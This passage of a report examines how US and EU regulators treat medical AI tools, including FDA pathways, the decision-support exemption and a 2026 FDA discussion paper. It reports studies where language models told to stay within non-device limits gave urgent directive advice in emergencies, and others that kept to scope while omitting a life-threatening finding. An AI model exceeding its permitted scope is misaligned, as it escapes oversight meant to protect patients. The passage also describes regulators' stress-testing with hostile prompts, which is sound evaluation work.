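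In a comparison with general models, Doctorina had the best diagnostic scores, followed by Kimi K3, but Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead on tests and treatment. This and the earlier comparisons suggest that building a tool for medicine gives no dependable advantage unless the developer also evaluates it on the questions its users ask.

### Whether doctors accept broad tools

Until recently, experience supported the claim that doctors accept narrow tools more readily. Cahan and Cimino observed in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2017) that narrow programs such as electrocardiogram readers had become ubiquitous, while general diagnostic programs had not. Language models have changed this. Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI in their practice, and that OpenEvidence estimates its own share at 40%. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass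 medical AI tools in physician tests* cites a March 2026 report by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which 74% of physicians used AI daily, up ten percentage points in a year.

These figures need some caution because OpenEvidence and Doximity both profit from doctors' use of AI, and "using AI" can include writing notes and letters. The number of questions US physicians send OpenEvidence, more than a million a day according to *Expert Evaluation*, is more direct evidence.

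Most of these questions don't ask for a diagnosis. The most common theme in the researchers' sample was drug treatment and side effects, followed by the evaluation and management of patients, and then diagnosis and prognosis. One doctor asked which laboratory tests to order each year after weight-loss surgery, and another asked what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. The sample excluded requests for translation, summaries and paperwork, and it drew equally on each specialty, so it doesn't show exactly how doctors divide their time with the tool. But the ranking matches the older finding that doctors search the literature for treatments far more often than for diagnoses.

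Doctors have therefore accepted a broad tool, but they often use it for one narrow question at a time, as the designers of QMR had hoped. They no longer have to learn a special vocabulary or spend an hour entering findings. The low effort probably matters more to them than the tool's scope. This also fits the experience with PUFF and the HELP alerts.

Wide use is weak evidence of reliability. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Some doctors choose a tool based on the question. Adam Rodman, a physician who helped lead the AMIE study, for example, uses OpenEvidence for simple facts such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

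## How the US Food and Drug Administration treats the scope of a tool

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI. As of September 2026, none of them used generative AI, which produces text or images, according to a health department spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive. Many US doctors already use large language models, which are a form of generative AI. This gap exists partly because the FDA reviews a device against a stated purpose. That process suits narrow tools, but many broad ones never go through it.

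### From a claim to a clearance

A device usually reaches the US market through these steps:

1. The maker states the intended use. The FDA can also consider advertisements and other evidence of what the maker means the product to do.
2. The FDA places the device in one of three classes according to its intended use and risk, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk).
3. For most Class II devices, the maker looks for a predicate, an earlier device with the same intended use that is already legally on the market. In an application called a 510(k), the maker shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The technology may differ if it raises no different questions about safety or effectiveness.
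4. If there is no predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new type of device. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.
5. The maker supplies evidence that matches the claim, from the kinds of patients, users and settings that it names.
6. The authorisation covers only that claim. Adding a disease or a new group of patients usually requires another application.

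IDx-DR had no predicate, so its maker took the De Novo route in 2018. EyeArt, a rival retinopathy tool, took the 510(k) route in 2020 with IDx-DR as its predicate.

A company that claimed its software could suggest diagnoses for any adult would have a much harder time with the FDA. It would struggle to find a predicate with the same intended use, and testing the software on a list of diagnoses as long as DXplain's could take hundreds of thousands of confirmed cases. The list would also include heart attacks and strokes, so the FDA would probably regulate the software according to its most dangerous errors. Companies can avoid this by claiming less than their software does. For example, Aidoc's breakthrough designation is based on four findings, although the software is meant to cover more than 100.

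A narrow claim about what a tool does makes FDA review simpler, partly because reviewers don't assess conditions outside that claim. For example, they don't count missed glaucoma as an error when reviewing a retinopathy tool. The FDA also doesn't regulate how doctors practise, so a doctor may use a cleared tool on patients outside its intended use, for whom the review provides little information.

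### Software outside the device rules

Some decision-support software doesn't need FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o) to the main US law on drugs and devices, and this section exempts software that meets four conditions.

| Condition | A tool that fails it |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | IDx-DR, which analyses photographs |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines | Software that analyses a raw heart tracing |
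| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A chatbot that advises patients on treatment |
| It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software | A program that gives a treatment and no reasons |

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains how the agency interprets these conditions. In the 2022 version, the agency read "recommendations" strictly, so software could qualify if it offered a doctor several options but not if it gave one specific answer. The agency relaxed this in January 2026. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, provided it meets the other conditions. Such software may still legally be a device, and the agency could change its enforcement policy.

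Software for time-critical decisions remains a device under the revised guidance, because a doctor who must act at once has no time to review the basis for its output. The 2022 version gave an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example. A sepsis alert can therefore need clearance even if it uses only the patient's record and is meant for a doctor or nurse.

These rules do not follow the division between narrow and broad tools. IDx-DR answers only one question but needs authorisation because it reads images. DXplain covers more than 2,000 diseases and could well be exempt, because it gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses and they can check the findings behind each one. A language model that answers a doctor's question and cites its sources might also be exempt, though it is less clear that the doctor can review how it reached the answer.

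The exemption relies on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes, which is reasonable when the doctor has time and knows the subject. But a doctor who can check a recommendation may not do so. The physicians in the dermatology experiment accepted a language model's wrong answers along with its right ones.

A general chatbot also escapes review, in its case because its maker doesn't claim a medical purpose. A patient may still describe chest pain to it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that this is one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Companies also have an incentive to stay outside the rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, said most of them are concentrating on products such as administrative tools until the FDA explains what it will require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

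### Keeping a language model within its limits

A company that relies on the exemption has to keep its software within it. Older programs are limited by their design. DXplain, for example, cannot order a drug. A language model can write anything, so the company has to restrict it, and the easiest way is to give the model an instruction.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support output* (2025), Weissman and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria, told them to stay within the limits for non-device software, and asked them about preventive care and emergencies. Both models could stay within the limits on preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave specific, urgent direction that the FDA treats as a device function. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

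Stricter adherence to scope could still leave patients at risk. In Shin's radiology experiment, four models told to discuss only a lung nodule fully complied and never mentioned a life-threatening finding. Weissman's models exceeded their limits in the situation where giving no response could do the most harm. A company therefore has to decide what its software should do when a patient's problem falls outside its scope, and not responding is often the wrong choice.

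Another approach is to leave the medical decision to ordinary software. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared a tool from UpDoc through a 510(k) in December 2025. The tool's language model talks with the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the treatment and a clinician supervises. Testers can check the protocol in the traditional way, but they still have to check that the model understands the patient and reports the protocol's answer correctly.

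The UpDoc clearance seems to conflict with the spokesperson's statement that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device. The agency may not count a device as generative AI if its medical decisions come from fixed rules, but neither source explains the discrepancy.

### Clearance and evidence

Easier review would clearly benefit patients if it led to better evidence. Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and published research for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

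| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Linked to a trial with posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Linked to a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, often with small groups of similar patients. The count probably misses some evidence, because many makers test image readers on stored scans, which doesn't require a registered trial, and a study that never names the device is hard to link to it. Showing an effect on deaths would also be a demanding test for software that only measures the size of an organ. Even so, three devices out of 1,357 is very few, and the list includes tools for serious conditions.

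The FDA's routes to market explain part of this. In a 510(k) review, the FDA decides whether a device is equivalent to an earlier one, its predicate, which may never have had a trial of its own. Small losses in performance can also build up along a chain of predicates. Suppose the first device has a sensitivity of 87%, and the FDA accepts successors up to two percentage points worse than the device before. The fifth successor could have a sensitivity of 77%. Reviewers can prevent this by holding every device to the same fixed target. Lunde also blames weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several centres.

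The count shows that a tool can be easy to validate and clear without anyone finding out whether it helps patients. Even the trial of IDx-DR measured how well the software detected retinopathy, not whether fewer people lost their sight. The count doesn't compare narrow devices with broad ones, so it can't show that narrow scope leads to worse evidence.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency's earlier work on AI had mostly concerned systems that make predictions, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The agency left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper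 describes.

The FDA's starting point is close to the argument for narrow tools. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's view that tests designed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. Those tests depend on trying a representative sample of inputs, and a language model may accept too many different inputs for this to be practical. The FDA has also noted that generative AI products can give different answers to the same input and may rely on models that change often.

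The paper describes a way to judge risk on two scales. One measures how independently a function acts. It runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports these examples from the paper:

| | Less harm from an error | More harm from an error |
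|---|---|---|
| Advises | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to change an insulin dose |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

Neither scale measures breadth. A narrow tool that makes a diagnosis without a doctor, as IDx-DR does, could rank as riskier than a broad one that only supplies information. Breadth matters indirectly, because a system that will discuss anything has functions across the grid. Such a system can also begin a conversation with general information and gradually move towards telling the patient what to do, so the FDA would judge whole conversations rather than single replies.

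A tool's position on the grid depends on what it does and who uses it. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer would not make it less directive, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* warns companies that the label "informational" may not protect them either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output may carry more risk when it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist. A measurement that doesn't tell anyone what to do can still be risky if its user cannot check it.

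### Testing software like doctors

Medical schools and licensing boards test doctors on a sample of knowledge and skills rather than on every possible patient, supervise their early practice, and keep some oversight afterwards. The paper describes a similar "competency-based" approach for generative AI, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. It draws on recent proposals by researchers who consider the technology "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the existing rules.

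The first part would be benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of standard tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

| Group | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, clear communication |
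| Generalisability | Consistent answers when the wording changes, and equal performance across groups of patients |
| Agents (software that carries out tasks in several steps) | Safe planning, noticing errors in other tools, asking a person before an irreversible step |

Companies would have to prove that their device stays within scope. Testers would try to push the device beyond its intended use with hostile prompts, emotional appeals and long conversations. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. Together with the test for recognising emergencies, these tests address the problem in Weissman's and Shin's results, since a good device would decline to treat a condition outside its scope but still tell the patient to seek urgent help.

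The second part, clinical confirmation, would check how the device performs in realistic use. The paper describes five methods, from the least demanding to the most:

1. Testing the device on records of past patients.
2. Running it silently alongside normal care.
3. Having actors play patients.
4. Asking clinicians to judge its output on real cases.
5. Carrying out a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

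Higher-risk functions would need stronger evidence, and many devices would not need a prospective study. Companies would have to test the finished product, including its instructions and interface, because results for the underlying model alone are weak evidence of how the device performs. The FDA also suggests that testers may sometimes need to assess the software and its user together. The Oxford study supports this, since people using the models did far worse than the models alone, which a benchmark of the models would not have shown.

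The comparison with doctors has limits. A language model that answers hard questions correctly may still get easy ones wrong, and it may change its answer when a question is reworded. An examiner can assume that a doctor will do neither. Public tests may also have been in a model's training data, as the paper acknowledges. It is also unclear what score should count as a pass. DHInsights points out that there is no fixed number of mistakes human clinicians are allowed to make on which to base one.

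### More monitoring, less proof beforehand

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is released if the company monitored the device more closely afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in patients or in the underlying model. The agency asked whether other AI systems could do some of this work.

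As a rough illustration of this trade, suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. A test of 300 conversations before release would have a 74% chance of finding no such error. If clinicians then reviewed 1,000 random conversations a month and recognised every error, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within three months. But if 100,000 patients a month used the chatbot, about 300 would have received dangerous advice in those three months.

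Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favors trading study before release for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release measures one version of a tool on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The surge in sepsis alerts during the pandemic supports this argument, though such alerts can also distort the records that researchers use to check them.

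Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will follow through. The agency has said before that data collected after release could make up for uncertainty, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

### Responses to the paper

The public could comment until 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice.

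The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) accepts the two scales as a guide to evidence and risk control but opposes using them as a new classification system. It warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design around them. It also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. The FDA treats such software as riskier because patients usually can't tell when an answer is wrong, which seems a sound reason when no professional sees the output first.

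The Chamber also rejects broad claims of "competency". It wants companies to test specific tasks under a defined intended use, such as collecting a patient's history or recognising when the patient needs urgent care. This approach applies the argument for narrow tools to the parts of a broad one, and it would give testers something definite to measure. The problem of open-ended inputs would remain, because patients can describe their symptoms in any words they like.

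Health care providers were more concerned about who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, since developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. Responses to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices were similarly divided. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted no new requirements. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and worried about the cost to rural hospitals.

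Lawyers disagreed about how much of the paper is new. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be new names for steps that device makers already follow, and thinks the suggestions for pre-release testing fit existing procedures. Lenz also thinks the paper doesn't explain how a company should set its pass marks when a device's outputs vary. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over software that can do a doctor's work. US states license doctors, so a federal test of clinical competence could overlap with the states' role.

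According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices in the first place, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

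### The European Union's rule

European law treats breadth more strictly. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 does not exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, which requires a check by an independent body. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

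When a tool meets more than one of these, the strictest class applies. A tool for one minor decision can therefore stay in Class IIa, while a system that suggests diagnoses across all of medicine should in principle be in Class III, because a patient's life can depend on some of those diagnoses. The European Commission proposed easing the rules for software in December 2025. A general chatbot can fall outside European device law, as it does American law, because both depend on the purpose the maker declares.
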